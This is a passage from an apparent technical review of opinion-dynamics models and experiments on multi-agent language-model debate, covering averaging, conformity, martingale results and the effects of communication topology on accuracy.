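x(i, t+1) = x(i, t) + α Σⱼ [x(j, t) − x(i, t)] + βᵢ[bᵢ − x(i, t)].

The sum covers the agents that i reads. The equation is DeGroot's model when βᵢ = 0 and has the Friedkin-Johnsen form when the anchor is set to the starting opinion.

Fit was measured by R², which is 1 for perfect predictions of how opinions change and 0 for predictions no better than the average change. On the data used for fitting, the hidden-anchor model scored 0.61 to 0.86, DeGroot 0.12 to 0.30 and Friedkin-Johnsen 0.30 to 0.37. But the hidden-anchor model has more free parameters, so it was almost certain to fit this data at least as well as the others. The table shows how the three models did on runs not used for fitting.

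| Language model | DeGroot | Friedkin-Johnsen | Hidden anchor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 70B | 0.05 | 0.04 | 0.44 |
| Qwen3 32B | 0.10 | 0.10 | 0.08 |
| gpt-oss-20b | 0.13 | 0.12 | −0.94 |

The anchor clearly improved predictions only for Llama, and it made them far worse for gpt-oss-20b. But averaging did not describe the other two models well, since a score of 0.13 leaves most of the movement unexplained. As Pokharel and Dantu acknowledge, the positive result comes from one language model, and the anchor is inferred from the agents' answers; nobody has located it inside the model. In 46% to 87% of cases, depending on the language model, the data from a single run could not rule out that an agent had no anchor.

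The same movement has two other possible explanations. An agent might do better on a second attempt even without a peer, and the experiment included no agents who revised alone. It can also be rational for agents to leave the starting range when they learn something from each other. If two agents start from even odds and each has independent evidence favouring an answer by 3 to 1, each should give it a probability of 0.75. If they share the evidence, the odds become 9 to 1 and both should move to 0.90, whereas averaging would leave them at 0.75. This explanation is less likely for Llama's overshoots because all the agents in the diagnosis task saw the same symptoms.

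Agents can also move away from one another, which would require a negative weight in DeGroot's model. *Collective Opinion Dynamics in Structured LLM Populations* (Cau, Failla and Rossetti, 2026) let agents accept, reject or ignore an argument about whether a ship remains the same after all its parts have been replaced. Opinions ran from 0 to 6, and an agent at 4 that rejected the argument of an agent at 2 moved to 5. The language model chose to reject, but the program set the direction and size of the step, so the simulation is not evidence that agents would become more extreme if they chose their own new opinions. Groups converged more readily when links joined agents with different views, which supports the idea that networks matter by controlling exposure. The outcome also depended on the relative size of the opposing camps and on which language model the agents used.

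### From a slight lean to a consensus

A group can end up unanimous for a reason that neither averaging nor a strong bias explains. In the model of Okawa (2026), in *Emergence of Biased Consensus in Multi-Agent LLM Debates*, agents choose between two options and feel some pressure to match the others. Let m be the balance of opinion, from −1 if all choose one option to 1 if all choose the other. In a large group of identical agents,

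m(t+1) = tanh[(λ z m(t) + h) / T].

The function tanh maps any number to a value between −1 and 1. Here λ is the strength of conformity, z is the number of agents each agent reads, h is the agents' own lean towards an option, and T is the temperature, the setting that controls how random a language model's output is. The model comes from physics, where it describes how atoms in a magnet line up.

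When x is small, tanh(x) is close to x, so each round multiplies a slight imbalance by roughly λz/T. The imbalance grows if this ratio is above 1 and stays small if it is below 1. Suppose the agents lean slightly towards one option, with h/T = 0.05, so that about 52% choose it when they answer alone. At a ratio of 2, the share rises over five rounds of reading to 57%, 67%, 81%, 93% and 97%. At a ratio of 0.5, it levels off at about 55%. In a small group, chance makes the change from one outcome to the other gradual, without a sharp threshold at 1.

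The number of links matters here for a different reason than in DeGroot's model. DeGroot's agents divide a fixed amount of attention among the peers they read, so ten peers who agree have no more total influence than two if the agent keeps the same weight on itself. Okawa's agents add up the pressure from their peers, so ten who agree exert five times as much as two. Halving the links in Okawa's model halves the ratio, which can be enough to keep a slight lean from spreading. The model's other remedies are a higher temperature, less conformist agents, and a mixture of agents that lean in different directions or respond differently to pressure.

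Okawa tested eleven language models on choices with no right answer, such as picking the letter O or I, or deciding whether Jane or John should get a set of tasks. Consensus was stronger at lower temperatures and weaker in sparser networks. Mixing GPT-4.1, Llama 405B and DeepSeek agents narrowed the range of final balances from between −0.7 and 0.5 to between −0.5 and 0.2. In more realistic tasks, low temperatures similarly led groups choosing investments to concentrate more heavily on American shares, and groups judging the quality of AI answers to favour those from their own model. Performance also fell, but combining agents with different temperatures improved it and reduced the bias.

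Agreement at a low temperature is weak evidence of conformity on its own, because identical agents with a slight bias and little randomness will all pick the same option even if they never communicate. Growth in the imbalance from one round to the next is better evidence, and in the realistic tasks the first-round bias did develop into a consensus within one or two rounds. The negative conformity fitted to the GPT models in the task with names is harder to reconcile with the theory. Negative conformity should prevent any bias from growing, yet the paper reports that low temperatures amplify weak biases in GPT-4.1 Nano, among other models. The paper also contradicts itself on whether showing agents one another's confidence raises or lowers conformity.

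Conformity can also help when most agents start out right, because copying the majority corrects the rest. *Social structure and the effects of conformity* (Zollman, 2010) presents a mathematical model in which conformity makes groups more reliable in some circumstances.

### When less communication might help

Zollman's better-known result, from *The Communication Structure of Epistemic Communities* (2007), concerns agents who seek out evidence. In one example, four medical researchers compare a familiar treatment with a new one. They put the chance that the new treatment is better at 0.33, 0.49, 0.51 and 0.66. Each works on whichever treatment seems better, so only the last two try the new one. The new treatment is better, but both get unlucky results, each of which has a probability of 0.6 if the treatment is worse and 0.4 if it is better.

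If all four share these results and update by the rules of probability, their estimates fall to 0.18, 0.30, 0.32 and 0.46. All are now below one half, so everyone returns to the familiar treatment. More work on that treatment provides no information about the new one, so the group never discovers its mistake. The chance of two such misleading results is 0.4 × 0.4 = 0.16. If the most optimistic researcher had seen only her own result, her estimate would have been about 0.56, so she would have tried the new treatment again and might have corrected the group's mistake.

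Zollman simulated groups of up to about ten researchers in a ring, in a ring with one member linked to everyone (a wheel), and in a fully connected network, with 10,000 runs for each. Researchers in the ring found the better option most often and those in the fully connected network least often, but the fully connected researchers were much faster when they succeeded. He then tried every possible network of three to six researchers. Among the networks of six, density predicted success better than any other common network measure, and sparser networks did better. Whether some researchers had more links than others made no difference. So the harm came from how many researchers saw the same bad results at once. In DeGroot's model, by contrast, the number of links in a regular network affects only how quickly agents converge.

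*The Communication Structure of Epistemic Communities* calls this trade-off between speed and reliability robust, and says in a footnote that the order of the three networks does not depend on how much better the good option is. Rosenstock, Bruner and O'Connor disagreed after rerunning the simulations over a much wider range of settings (*In Epistemic Networks, Is Less Really More?*, 2017). The original runs compared success rates of 50% and 50.1%, which are very hard to tell apart. With ten researchers each running 1,000 trials a round, the ring's advantage was below 2% when the better option succeeded 51% of the time, and disappeared at 52.5%.

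Larger groups also gained less from the ring. With 100 researchers and the original success rates, the fully connected network found the better option in 99.12% of runs and the ring in all of them, but the ring took an average of 1,977 rounds, compared with 20 for the fully connected network. The ring helped noticeably only when learning was hard because the group was small, each member collected little data, or the options were nearly equal.

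The reply limits the result to fewer cases but does not overturn it. Rosenstock and colleagues never found the order of the two networks reversed in this model, although they cite a related model in which the fully connected network does better because agents keep trying both options. The preprint, Rosenstock, O'Connor and Bruner (2016), had gone further and called reducing communication "a robustly poor recommendation", which is too strong for cases where the effect does occur and the group has time to spare. *Social network structure and the achievement of consensus* (Zollman, 2012) also takes a qualified position, concluding that more contact can help a group reach both agreement and the truth, but does not always do so.

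Zollman's result applies more directly to agents that run code, search for documents or perform experiments between rounds than to standard AI debates. The mechanism depends on researchers who collect new data, and who stop collecting data on an option once they lose faith in it. A standard debate often has few agents and a hard question, conditions that seem to favor sparse networks, but it brings in no new evidence that could revive an abandoned idea. When agents do gather evidence between rounds, sharing every early failure could lead all of them to drop a good approach at once.

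### Whether an argument is correct

In the four-agent example, the informed agent gains influence from its position, not from a better argument. The equations would be the same if 0.9 were the probability it gave to a wrong answer. DeGroot's weights describe how much one agent trusts another, but they don't depend on whether a particular message contains a valid calculation. The same is true of stubbornness, hidden anchors and conformity. Choi and colleagues' proof that debate leaves expected accuracy unchanged also assumes that agents count their peers' answers without checking them.

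The data don't suggest that changes in opinion are a sign of learning. In the diagnosis experiment, Llama's opinions moved the most, but its groups were right in only 43% of runs, compared with 57% for each of the other models. Pokharel and Dantu say that the dynamics they model are separate from correctness. The discussions about Noah and contested political topics had no answer key, so a good fit there could not show learning.

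Okawa's model allows for a pull towards the right answer, though the controlled tests set it to zero because their tasks had no right answer. Each agent has its own pull, which doesn't get stronger when a peer supplies a clear proof or weaker when a peer supplies a bad one. To describe agents that check the working they read, as some did in the train-journey example, a model would need weights that depend on the content of each message, high for working that passes the check and low for working that fails. The equations cannot show how far language models actually weigh messages in this way.

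## The proof that debate leaves expected accuracy unchanged

DeGroot's agents tell one another their exact probabilities, but agents in an ordinary debate pass on answers, and an agent that thinks one answer is 60% likely may still give the other. Choi and colleagues include this randomness in their model and use it to prove that reading other agents' answers leaves an agent, on average, exactly as likely to be right as before.

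### Beliefs as counts

The model gives each agent a count for every possible answer. An agent with counts (3, 2) behaves as if it had seen three votes for the right answer and two for a wrong one. Each round has three steps.

1. The agent draws a set of probabilities from a Dirichlet distribution, a standard way of turning counts into uncertain probabilities, and uses them to draw its answer. Averaged over the first draw, its chance of giving an answer is that answer's share of the counts, here 3/5 for the right one.
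2. It reads its neighbours' answers. The model includes the agent itself among its neighbours.
3. For each answer it reads, it adds one to the matching count.

In symbols, let a(i, k, t) be agent i's count for answer k after t rounds of reading, S(i, t) the sum of its counts, and c(i, k, t) the number of its neighbours who have just given answer k. Then

a(i, k, t+1) = a(i, k, t) + c(i, k, t).

The agent's belief in answer 1 is p(i, t) = a(i, 1, t) / S(i, t). If answer 1 is right, this is also the agent's probability of answering correctly.

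Adding counts in this way follows the rules of probability for estimating how often each answer comes up. It poorly describes someone trying to learn which answer is true, because the rule doesn't connect an answer's popularity with its truth.

### How a vote magnifies a small lead

The first theorem concerns agents who never communicate. Suppose N agents have the same counts, there are K possible answers, and the right answer's probability exceeds that of its nearest rival by Δ. If N is greater than K/Δ², then

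P(vote is right) ≥ 1 − exp[−N(Δ/√K − 1/√N)²].

The right-hand side approaches 1 as N grows, so a large enough group will almost certainly vote correctly even if the correct answer's lead is small. The correct answer can lead without a majority, for example with a probability of 0.4 when three wrong answers have 0.2 each.

The guarantee is very conservative. With counts of (3, 2), the lead is 0.2 and the formula gives no guarantee for groups of 50 or fewer, yet the exact probability that the vote is right is 0.648 with three agents, 0.75 with eleven and 0.98 with 101. But the right answer must be the most likely one. If each agent is right with probability 0.4, three of them vote correctly with probability 0.352, and adding agents lowers that probability further.

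This explains why real votes stop improving. *Efficient MAP Estimation of LLM Judgment Performance with Prior Transfer* (2025) compared panels of language-model judges with the usual formula for independent voters of equal accuracy. The formula predicted that errors would keep falling as the panel grew, but the actual error rate stayed level. The judges tended to be nearly all right or nearly all wrong about a question. Suppose agents are right 90% of the time on four fifths of questions and 20% of the time on the rest. Their average accuracy is 76%, but a majority vote of any size will do no better than about 80%, because voting makes the wrong answer more likely on the harder questions.

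### Why belief stays where it is

A martingale is a random quantity whose expected next value equals its present value. The second theorem says that an agent's belief in the right answer is a martingale if its neighbours hold, on average, the same belief as the agent:

(1/n) Σⱼ p(j, t) = p(i, t),

where the sum covers the agent's n neighbours, including itself.

Let p be the agent's belief in the right answer and S its total count, so that it starts with Sp counts for the right answer. It then adds n counts, of which an expected np are for the right answer. Its expected new belief is therefore (Sp + np)/(S + n), which equals p.

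If three fully connected agents each start with counts (3, 2), they all read the same three answers and so end up with the same new counts, which add up to 8.

| Right answers among the first three | Probability | Each agent's new belief | Chance that a new vote is right |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0.216 | 6/8 = 0.750 | 0.844 |
| 2 | 0.432 | 5/8 = 0.625 | 0.684 |
| 1 | 0.288 | 4/8 = 0.500 | 0.500 |
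| 0 | 0.064 | 3/8 = 0.375 | 0.316 |
| Weighted average | | 0.600 | 0.642 |

The expected belief is still 0.6, but the vote's accuracy falls from 0.648 to 0.642. The agents have all updated on the same lucky or unlucky set of answers, so they are now more likely to be wrong together. The chance that all three are wrong rises from 6.4% to 7.8%, and a vote can't correct a mistake that everyone makes. The vote's accuracy falls to 0.639 after a second round of reading and to 0.637 after a third.

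The loss is small because the agents in this model never fully agree. As their counts grow, each new answer changes their beliefs less, and those beliefs settle somewhere between 0 and 1. Real agents usually converge on one answer, as Du and colleagues observed. If these three agents converged while their average accuracy stayed at 0.6, the vote would also be right with probability 0.6, so voting would no longer improve accuracy.

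The theorem concerns each agent's average belief, which the result of a vote need not follow. It therefore does not prove that debate can never beat a vote, although later papers sometimes describe it that way. With counts of (2, 3), the independent vote is right with probability 0.352 and a vote after one round with probability 0.358. Sharing errors helps slightly here because it weakens the group's lean towards the wrong answer.

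### What the proof assumes

The result depends on three assumptions.

1. Every answer counts equally, whoever gives it and however sure they are.
2. Only answers change beliefs. A correct derivation and a lucky guess have the same effect.
3. An agent's neighbours hold, on average, the same belief as the agent.

Agents that share a model and a prompt come closest to satisfying the third assumption. When agents differ, their individual beliefs change. Suppose three fully connected agents have counts (4, 1), (3, 2) and (1, 4), so their beliefs are 0.8, 0.6 and 0.2. After one round, the expected beliefs are 0.7, 0.575 and 0.325. The best agent has become less accurate and the worst more accurate, but the average is still 0.533. Choi and colleagues prove that this average is a martingale if the agents are fully connected and all have the same total count.

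The higher an agent's total count, the harder it is to persuade. If the best agent starts with (40, 10) instead of (4, 1), it still believes the right answer with probability 0.8, but three new answers barely affect it, and the expected average rises to 0.562. If the worst agent instead has the high count, with (10, 40), the expected average falls to 0.498. So debate helps in this model when the agents who know more are also harder to persuade.

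### What the theorem implies for topology

Choi and colleagues show that their condition holds for identical agents who are fully connected, for agents who read only themselves, and for separate groups whose members are identical and read everyone in their own group. Expected accuracy is the same in all these arrangements, even though they range from no links between agents to every possible link.

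The condition can fail when agents are arranged in a line. If three identical agents start with counts of (1, 1) and only the first answers correctly, their beliefs in the correct answer become 0.5, 0.4 and 0.25. The average is 0.383, so the middle agent's belief is expected to fall from 0.4 to 0.394 in the next round. A similar example shows that the condition can also fail in a ring of four.

But such movements cancel out. If the first agent is the only one to answer incorrectly, the middle agent goes to 0.6 and then expects to rise to 0.606. This is general because, under the update rule, each agent's expected new belief is a weighted average of its own belief and its neighbours' beliefs. Before anyone has answered, the expected beliefs therefore follow DeGroot's model, with agents who give themselves more weight each round. If all the agents start at 0.6, every average is 0.6, so no network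 fixed in advance can change their expected accuracy, whether or not it meets the condition in the theorem. Choi and colleagues suggest only that short debates in a ring stay close to a martingale.

The topology can still affect the vote because it determines how many errors the agents share. For three agents with counts (3, 2), the results after one round are as follows.

| Links | Expected belief of each agent | Chance that the vote is right |
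|---|---|---|
| None | 0.600 | 0.648 |
| A line | 0.600 | 0.644 |
| Fully connected | 0.600 | 0.642 |

Sparse networks do better, but by less than most experiments could detect. If changing the network makes a large difference in practice, at least one of the assumptions must be false for those agents.

*Efficient Multi-Agent Reasoning via Confidence-Guided Adaptive Debate* tries to avoid the theorem by having one leader consult peers only when it is uncertain. The paper proves that the leader's belief need not match the average belief of the peers it reads, so the theorem may not apply. That alone doesn't make the leader more accurate. In the count model, a leader at 0.5 gains by reading a peer at 0.7 but would lose if the two values were swapped.

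### Do real agents behave this way?

Choi and colleagues measured the average accuracy of five fully connected agents after each round and called the results essentially flat. Going by the paper's numbering, the first figure comes after the agents have already read each other's answers once, so the figures don't show how that first reading changed accuracy. The table also gives the accuracy of a single agent, for the model Qwen2.5-7B.

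| Task | Answering alone | After one round of reading | After five rounds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Arithmetic | 81.4% | 54.0% | 49.4% |
| School mathematics | 87.1% | 77.4% | 72.9% |
| Professional medicine | 78.7% | 80.2% | 80.2% |
| Formal logic | 49.1% | 49.4% | 40.5% |
| Completing a passage | 78.8% | 79.0% | 78.7% |
| Common-sense questions | 81.5% | 82.3% | 83.4% |
| Picking the more helpful or harmless reply | 47.7% | 46.1% | 45.6% |

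Accuracy changed by about two points or less on four of the seven tasks, as the theorem predicts. On arithmetic, it fell by 27 points as soon as agents read one another's answers. The theorem cannot explain such a fall among identical agents, so debate made individual answers less accurate on this task.

A more direct test froze debates between agents arranged in a ring at a given point and ran the next round five times. The average accuracy of the new answers differed from that of the previous answers by 0.5 to 2.3 points. This supports the theorem better than the flat averages do, because each comparison starts from the same history, but the test covered only formal logic and two small models.

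The measured accuracy also depends on how the researchers extract the agents' answers. With the extraction method from earlier work, debate appeared to beat the vote on school mathematics, 75.3% to 67.0%. When Choi and colleagues told agents to put their final answer in a fixed format, debate scored 88.7% and the vote 94.0%.

They also tried to make beliefs drift towards the truth. In one version, the program checked each answer against the answer key and kept correct answers from changing. After five rounds with fully connected agents, accuracy averaged 82.9% over the seven tasks, compared with 70.8% for ordinary debate and 76.9% for the independent vote. This method can't be used in practice because it needs the answer key, and the gain may have little to do with communication. An agent that is right 60% of the time, and keeps any correct answer it produces, will be right 84% of the time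 after two independent attempts, without reading any other agent's answers.

Two usable versions replaced the answer key with the majority answer. In one, agents kept an answer if it matched the previous majority. In the other, they adopted the majority's answer 30% of the time. These versions averaged 75.2% and 75.8%, better than ordinary debate but below the vote. This is unsurprising, since the vote already uses all the information in the majority answer.

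When agents share only their answers, a vote can be the best way to combine them. *Calibrate, Don't Curate* (2026) considers independent judges with known accuracies who choose between two equally likely answers. The best rule weights each judge's vote by log[p/(1 − p)], where p is that judge's accuracy. A judge who is right 90% of the time has a weight of 2.20, enough to outvote two judges who are right 60% of the time and have weights of 0.41 each. With these weights, the three judges are right 90% of the time as a group, compared with 79% under a simple majority. If all the judges are equally accurate and do better than chance, the best rule is a simple majority, and agents can improve on it only by exchanging something more informative than their answers.

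### When arguments carry evidence

Hu, Tan and colleagues (2025), in *Multi-Agent Debate for LLM Judges with Adaptive Stability Detection*, drop the assumption that only answers change beliefs, and with it the assumption that all messages count equally. In their model, each task has a true "concept", meaning the right way to understand it, and agents judge how well each full response fits each possible concept. An agent's belief in a concept after reading is proportional to

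P(concept) × P(task | concept) × Πⱼ P(response j | concept).

Because the model multiplies likelihood ratios, one strong argument can outweigh several weak ones. Suppose an agent starts with even odds between the right concept and a mistaken one. It reads two flawed arguments, each three times as likely under the mistaken concept, and one correct derivation, twenty times as likely under the right concept. A majority vote would pick the mistaken concept, but the agent's odds become 20/(3 × 3), or about 2.2 to 1, in favor of the right one, which is a belief of 0.69.

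Hu and colleagues use this model to argue that debate beats the initial majority vote. Their theorem assumes at least one "correct seed", a first response that fits the true concept better than any other concept. It also assumes that the true concept gives the best chance of a right answer, that the task is more likely under that concept than under any other, that no agent has ruled that concept out, and that responses are independent once the concept is known.

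Three independent agents who are each right 60% of the time contain at least one right answer in 93.6% of cases, but their majority vote is right in only 64.8%. If agents could always recognise a sound argument, debate could close that gap. This is the strongest reason to think communication can improve on a vote. The martingale theorem does not count against it, because the theorem assumes that agents ignore arguments.

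The theorem has weaker support as a description of actual debates. It doesn't cover tasks in which no agent starts with enough facts to produce a seed. Even when an agent does produce one, it may be too weak to persuade anyone. If the correct derivation in the example is only five times as likely under the right concept, the odds become 5/9 and belief in that concept falls to 0.36. Weak seeds are also a problem for an intermediate theorem in the paper, under which agents do better after reading any set of responses with a correct seed than after any set without one. One slightly helpful seed and two very misleading responses would leave the agents worse off than three nearly neutral responses.

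The independence assumption is a bigger problem. If the two flawed arguments come from copies of one model making the same mistake, the second adds no evidence. Counting the mistake once gives odds of 5/3 for the right concept, or a belief of 0.63, while counting it twice lowers that belief to 0.36. Shared errors can therefore reverse the result, and agents in a dense network see more copies of them. Hu and colleagues accept that copying or shared biases could break the assumption, but consider it reasonable when agents respond in parallel. It is more plausible for the first answers than for later ones, which agents write after reading the same messages.

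Ji (2026), in *More Debate, Same Evidence*, had three agents on one model judge whether a source supported a claim, and found that their second-round arguments added little that was new in meaning. Across six benchmarks, the panel's accuracy ranged from 8.5 points above a single agent's to 4.4 points below it. The single agent ran on a different variant of the model, so these figures don't isolate the effect of debate.

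### When confidence is informative

Zhu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Demystifying Multi-Agent Debate*, make a smaller change. They drop only the assumption that every answer counts equally, and keep the counts, the identical agents and the fully connected network. Each agent attaches a confidence between 0 and 1 to its answer, and the agents that read the answer add that number to the count instead of 1.

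They prove that if agents are more confident, on average, when they are right, then the expected belief in the right answer never falls and sometimes rises, which makes it a submartingale. Suppose the three agents with counts (3, 2) report a confidence of 0.9 when right and 0.5 when wrong. After one round, the expected belief rises from 0.6 to 0.636. A vote is then right with probability 0.695, compared with 0.648 for the independent vote.

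A rising belief does not always produce a better vote. If the agents report confidence of 0.80 when right and 0.78 when wrong, the expected belief rises to 0.602, but the vote is right with probability 0.646. The confidence signal is too weak to make up for the shared errors. The comparison with a simple vote also leaves out a better alternative, which is to choose the most confident of the original answers. In the first example, this would be right 93.6% of the time without any debate. To show that communication helps, a debate with confidence scores needs to beat a vote that uses the same scores.

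The theorem is also slightly too broad, because its proof treats the average of a ratio as the ratio of the averages. Suppose right answers have a confidence of 1 or 0.1 with equal probability, for an average of 0.55, while wrong answers always have 0.54. This meets the stated condition, but the expected belief of the three agents falls to about 0.598. The result does hold under the stricter condition that right answers are at least as likely as wrong ones to exceed any given level of confidence. Language models often sound sure when they are wrong, so Zhu and colleagues trained their agents to report confidence more accurately and to use it when revising.

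They also tried to start more debates with at least one correct answer present. Their program generates ten answers and starts the debate with five, chosen to include as many different answers as possible. The share of questions with at least one correct answer among the five rose from 79% to 91% with Qwen2.5-7B, and from 74% to 90% with Llama 3.1 8B. They prove that this makes the debate more likely to succeed, but the proof assumes that a wider range of starting answers never makes success less likely.

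That assumption can fail when agents only count answers. Suppose seven of the ten candidates are right and the other three give three different wrong answers. A random five would contain 3.5 right answers on average, while the varied five contain two right answers and all three wrong ones. Choosing for variety lowers the starting share of right answers from 70% to 40%, and agents who only count cannot recover the difference. Variety helps when a right answer would otherwise be missing, if the agents can recognise it from its reasoning or from informative confidence.

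## Experiments on fixed communication networks

In the counting model, changing who hears whom in a group of identical agents shifts the accuracy of their vote by less than a percentage point. A much larger effect among real agents would suggest that they do more than count answers. Experimenters look for such an effect by fixing several networks in advance, running the same questions through each, and comparing the results.

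The usual reference point is the experiment by Li and colleagues. It compared four networks of six agents, in which each agent read five, four, three or two of the others. The networks' densities are therefore 1, 4/5, 3/5 and 2/5, and the sparsest is a ring. Within each network, all agents have the same number of links, so none is better placed than another. In every network, the agents started from the same first-round answers and ended with a vote. GPT models answered 100 questions per task, and Mistral 7B, a small open model, answered 500. The table gives the percentage of correct answers.

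| Task and model | Independent vote | Density 1 | 4/5 | 3/5 | 2/5 (ring) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MATH, GPT-3.5 | 60.0 | 64.0 | 67.5 | 63.0 | 66.0 |
| School mathematics, GPT-3.5 | 80.0 | 84.5 | 83.5 | 86.5 | 84.5 |
| MathVista, GPT-4o | 53.0 | 58.2 | 57.8 | 55.4 | 59.4 |
| Helpfulness, GPT-3.5 | 57.0 | 58.5 | 59.0 | 57.0 | 59.0 |
| Helpfulness, Mistral 7B | 62.6 | 65.5 | 65.6 | 64.6 | 66.6 |
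| Harmlessness, GPT-3.5 | 67.0 | 67.5 | 67.0 | 67.5 | 68.5 |
| Harmlessness, Mistral 7B | 60.0 | 60.7 | 62.2 | 60.4 | 61.7 |

MATH is a collection of competition problems, and the experiment used only those on linear equations. MathVista combines mathematics with images. In the last four rows, the agents pick the better of two replies, and an answer is right if it matches a human rater's choice.

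Accuracy does not rise steadily as links are removed, which suggests that removing links does not help in itself. As density falls from 1 to 2/5, accuracy on MATH rises by 3.5 points, falls by 4.5 and then rises by 3. On school mathematics the best density is 3/5, which was the worst on MATH.

The differences are also small given the number of questions. The 3.5-point gap on MATH amounts to three or four questions out of 100. If only a dozen questions were answered correctly by one network and incorrectly by the other, chance would typically produce a net gap of about that size. The paper's margins of error, about two points on MATH, don't rule out chance, because every network answered the same 100 questions and a different 100 might have favoured a different network.

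The ring, however, matched or beat the fully connected network in every row and in two further tests, one with four agents on school mathematics and one with less random GPT-4o agents on MathVista. It won eight times and tied once, but some of these tests share a task and a model, and no win exceeds two points. These results are better evidence that a ring does no harm than that it helps. With six agents, the ring also cut the input by 33% to 54%. The reduction was smallest on MathVista, where the images add input, independent of the text, that no network can remove.

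### Why fewer links might help

Li and colleagues suggest that wrong solutions mislead an agent more when it reads more of them. They showed an agent two to five solutions to each of three school mathematics questions, varied the share that were correct, and repeated each test 100 times. Reading more solutions helped the agent when most were correct, but sharply reduced its chance of answering correctly when most were wrong.

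The net effect depends on how common each situation is, and three questions are too few to establish that. Suppose an agent adopts the majority answer among those it can see, including its own. It sees three answers in the ring and five at density 4/5. On an easy question, where each answer is right with probability 0.7, the majority is right 78.4% of the time in the ring and 83.7% in the denser network. On a hard question, where that probability is 0.3, the figures are 21.6% and 16.3%. The denser network gains as much on the easy question as it loses on the hard one, so under this rule the ring is more accurate overall only if hard questions outnumber easy ones. That is unlikely in these experiments, because single agents were right between 52% and 78% of the time.

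They also suggest that sparse groups do better because they take longer to agree. Once all the agents gave the same answer, they almost never changed it, so slower agreement leaves more rounds to correct a mistake. Sparser networks did take more rounds to agree, with both GPT-3.5 and Mistral 7B. But nobody checked whether the extra rounds caused the gains, and in later experiments longer debates usually lowered accuracy.

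### A stronger agent at the centre

When agents run on different models, it may matter which of them has the most links. Li and colleagues connected one GPT-3.5 agent and five Mistral 7B agents in a star and gave them the harmlessness task. Accuracy, averaged over the debate rounds, was 67.0% with GPT-3.5 at the centre and 65.8% with it at the edge. The independent vote's accuracy was 64.0%.

The direction of the effect fits the averaging model, in which the centre of a star has the most influence, and so does the timing. When GPT-3.5 was at the centre, the Mistral agents improved sharply after one round of reading. When it was at the edge, its answer took two rounds to reach most of them and had to pass through the weaker agent at the centre.

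But experiments involving GPT used 100 questions, so the gap amounts to about one question. The mixed group also did not clearly outperform GPT-3.5 agents alone, which scored 67.0% on this task in an independent vote. Which model is stronger also depends on the task. On helpfulness, a single Mistral 7B agent scored 60.8% and a single GPT-3.5 agent 56.5%, so the same star would have had the weaker model at its centre.

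### A central agent that writes the answer

Choi and colleagues compared three structures against an independent vote, using five agents and the seven tasks described earlier. One structure was fully connected, and another was a ring, which has a density of 1/2 with five agents. In the third, which they call centralised, one agent collects the others' replies and writes the updated answer in each round. The table shows average accuracy across the tasks, in percent.

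| Structure | Qwen2.5-7B: 2 rounds | 3 rounds | 5 rounds | Llama 3.1 8B: 2 rounds | 3 rounds | 5 rounds |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fully connected | 73.8 | 71.1 | 70.5 | 69.3 | 67.9 | 67.6 |
| Ring | 73.3 | 72.2 | 71.6 | 69.9 | 67.9 | 67.5 |
| Centralised | 65.5 | 66.1 | 66.7 | 60.9 | 60.5 | 56.7 |

The independent vote scored 76.9% with Qwen and 72.4% with Llama, better than any of the debates. The ring and the fully connected network scored within about a percentage point of each other.

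Large differences on individual tasks cancel out in these averages. After two rounds with Qwen, the ring was 8 points ahead on arithmetic and 8 points behind on formal logic. It was behind on formal logic with both models, after every number of rounds tested. The misleading-solutions explanation predicts the opposite pattern, because formal logic is much harder for these agents than arithmetic.

The two studies also differ on whether debate beats the vote. Fully connected debate did better than the vote in every row of Li's table, but worse on average in Choi's. Choi and colleagues suspect that faulty extraction of answers inflated the gains in earlier work, including Li's. This may be part of the reason, but Li's prompts also asked for the final answer in a fixed format, which should make extraction errors less likely. The models and most of the tasks also differed, so the disagreement remains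 unexplained.

The paper does not explain why the centralised structure performed poorly. One clue is that, with Qwen after two rounds, arithmetic and school mathematics account for 84% of the structure's shortfall against the fully connected network. The table below also gives the average agent's accuracy in the fully connected debate before the final vote.

| Task, Qwen2.5-7B | Centralised | Average agent, fully connected | Vote, fully connected | Independent vote |
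|---|---|---|---|---|
| Arithmetic | 43.0 | 48.8 | 76.0 | 99.0 |
| School mathematics | 73.0 | 72.7 | 88.7 | 94.0 |
| Professional medicine | 81.6 | 80.2 | 80.5 | 79.4 |
| Formal logic | 47.6 | 44.9 | 55.6 | 54.0 |
| Completing a passage | 81.0 | 78.8 | 80.3 | 80.3 |
| Common-sense questions | 85.7 | 82.8 | 85.7 | 83.0 |
| Picking the better reply | 46.7 | 46.0 | 49.7 | 48.7 |
| Average | 65.5 | 64.9 | 73.8 | 76.9 |

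The centralised structure scores about the same as a single agent that has read the others' answers, including with Llama (60.9% and 61.1%). So the central agent doesn't seem to be unusually bad at reading them. But the structure has no vote afterwards, so the central agent's mistakes go straight into the result. On arithmetic, the average agent in the fully connected debate was right less than half the time, yet the vote reached 76%, presumably because the wrong answers differed from one another.

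Reading other solutions may hurt so much on arithmetic because agents ran out of space. Replies were limited to 512 tokens and had to end with the answer in curly brackets, so an agent that worked through several solutions could hit the limit before giving its own answer. The results for a larger model, Qwen2.5-32B, hint at this. Alone, it scored 75.7% on school mathematics, well below the 7B version's 87.1%, but its independent vote scored 94.3%. A larger model from the same family is unlikely to be worse at school mathematics, so some of its answers may have been correct but unreadable to the scoring program. The study doesn't report how many replies reached the limit, so this explanation is a guess.

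Giving the agents professional roles, such as mathematician or lawyer, did not help the centralised structure. It scored 59.3% on school mathematics after two rounds, compared with 80.3% for the fully connected network, 89.0% for the ring and 93.7% for the vote. The fully connected network and the ring beat the vote on professional medicine, but only by five and three questions respectively, out of 272.

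### Planted mistakes and planted answers

*Understanding the Information Propagation Effects of Communication Topologies in LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems* (Shen, Liu and colleagues, 2025) planted answers to measure separately how networks spread right and wrong ones, which accuracy alone can't show. Six GPT-3.5 agents with different roles answered MMLU questions. For each network, the researchers collected 500 questions that the group got right and 500 that it got wrong. They instructed one agent to answer wrongly on the questions the group had got right, and put the right answer in one agent's prompt on the questions it had got wrong. Then they checked whether the group's result changed.

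They started with every permitted link and removed links at random until only a chain was left. Let Fᵢ be 1 if changing agent i's answer flips the group from right to wrong or the reverse, and 0 otherwise. With N agents, and dᵢ links attached to agent i, the sensitivity of the network on a question is

(1/N) Σᵢ Fᵢ / √dᵢ.

Planted mistakes had the most effect in the densest network and up to 19% less in the chain. The effect of planted right answers was smallest in the chain and 10.5% larger in the densest network.

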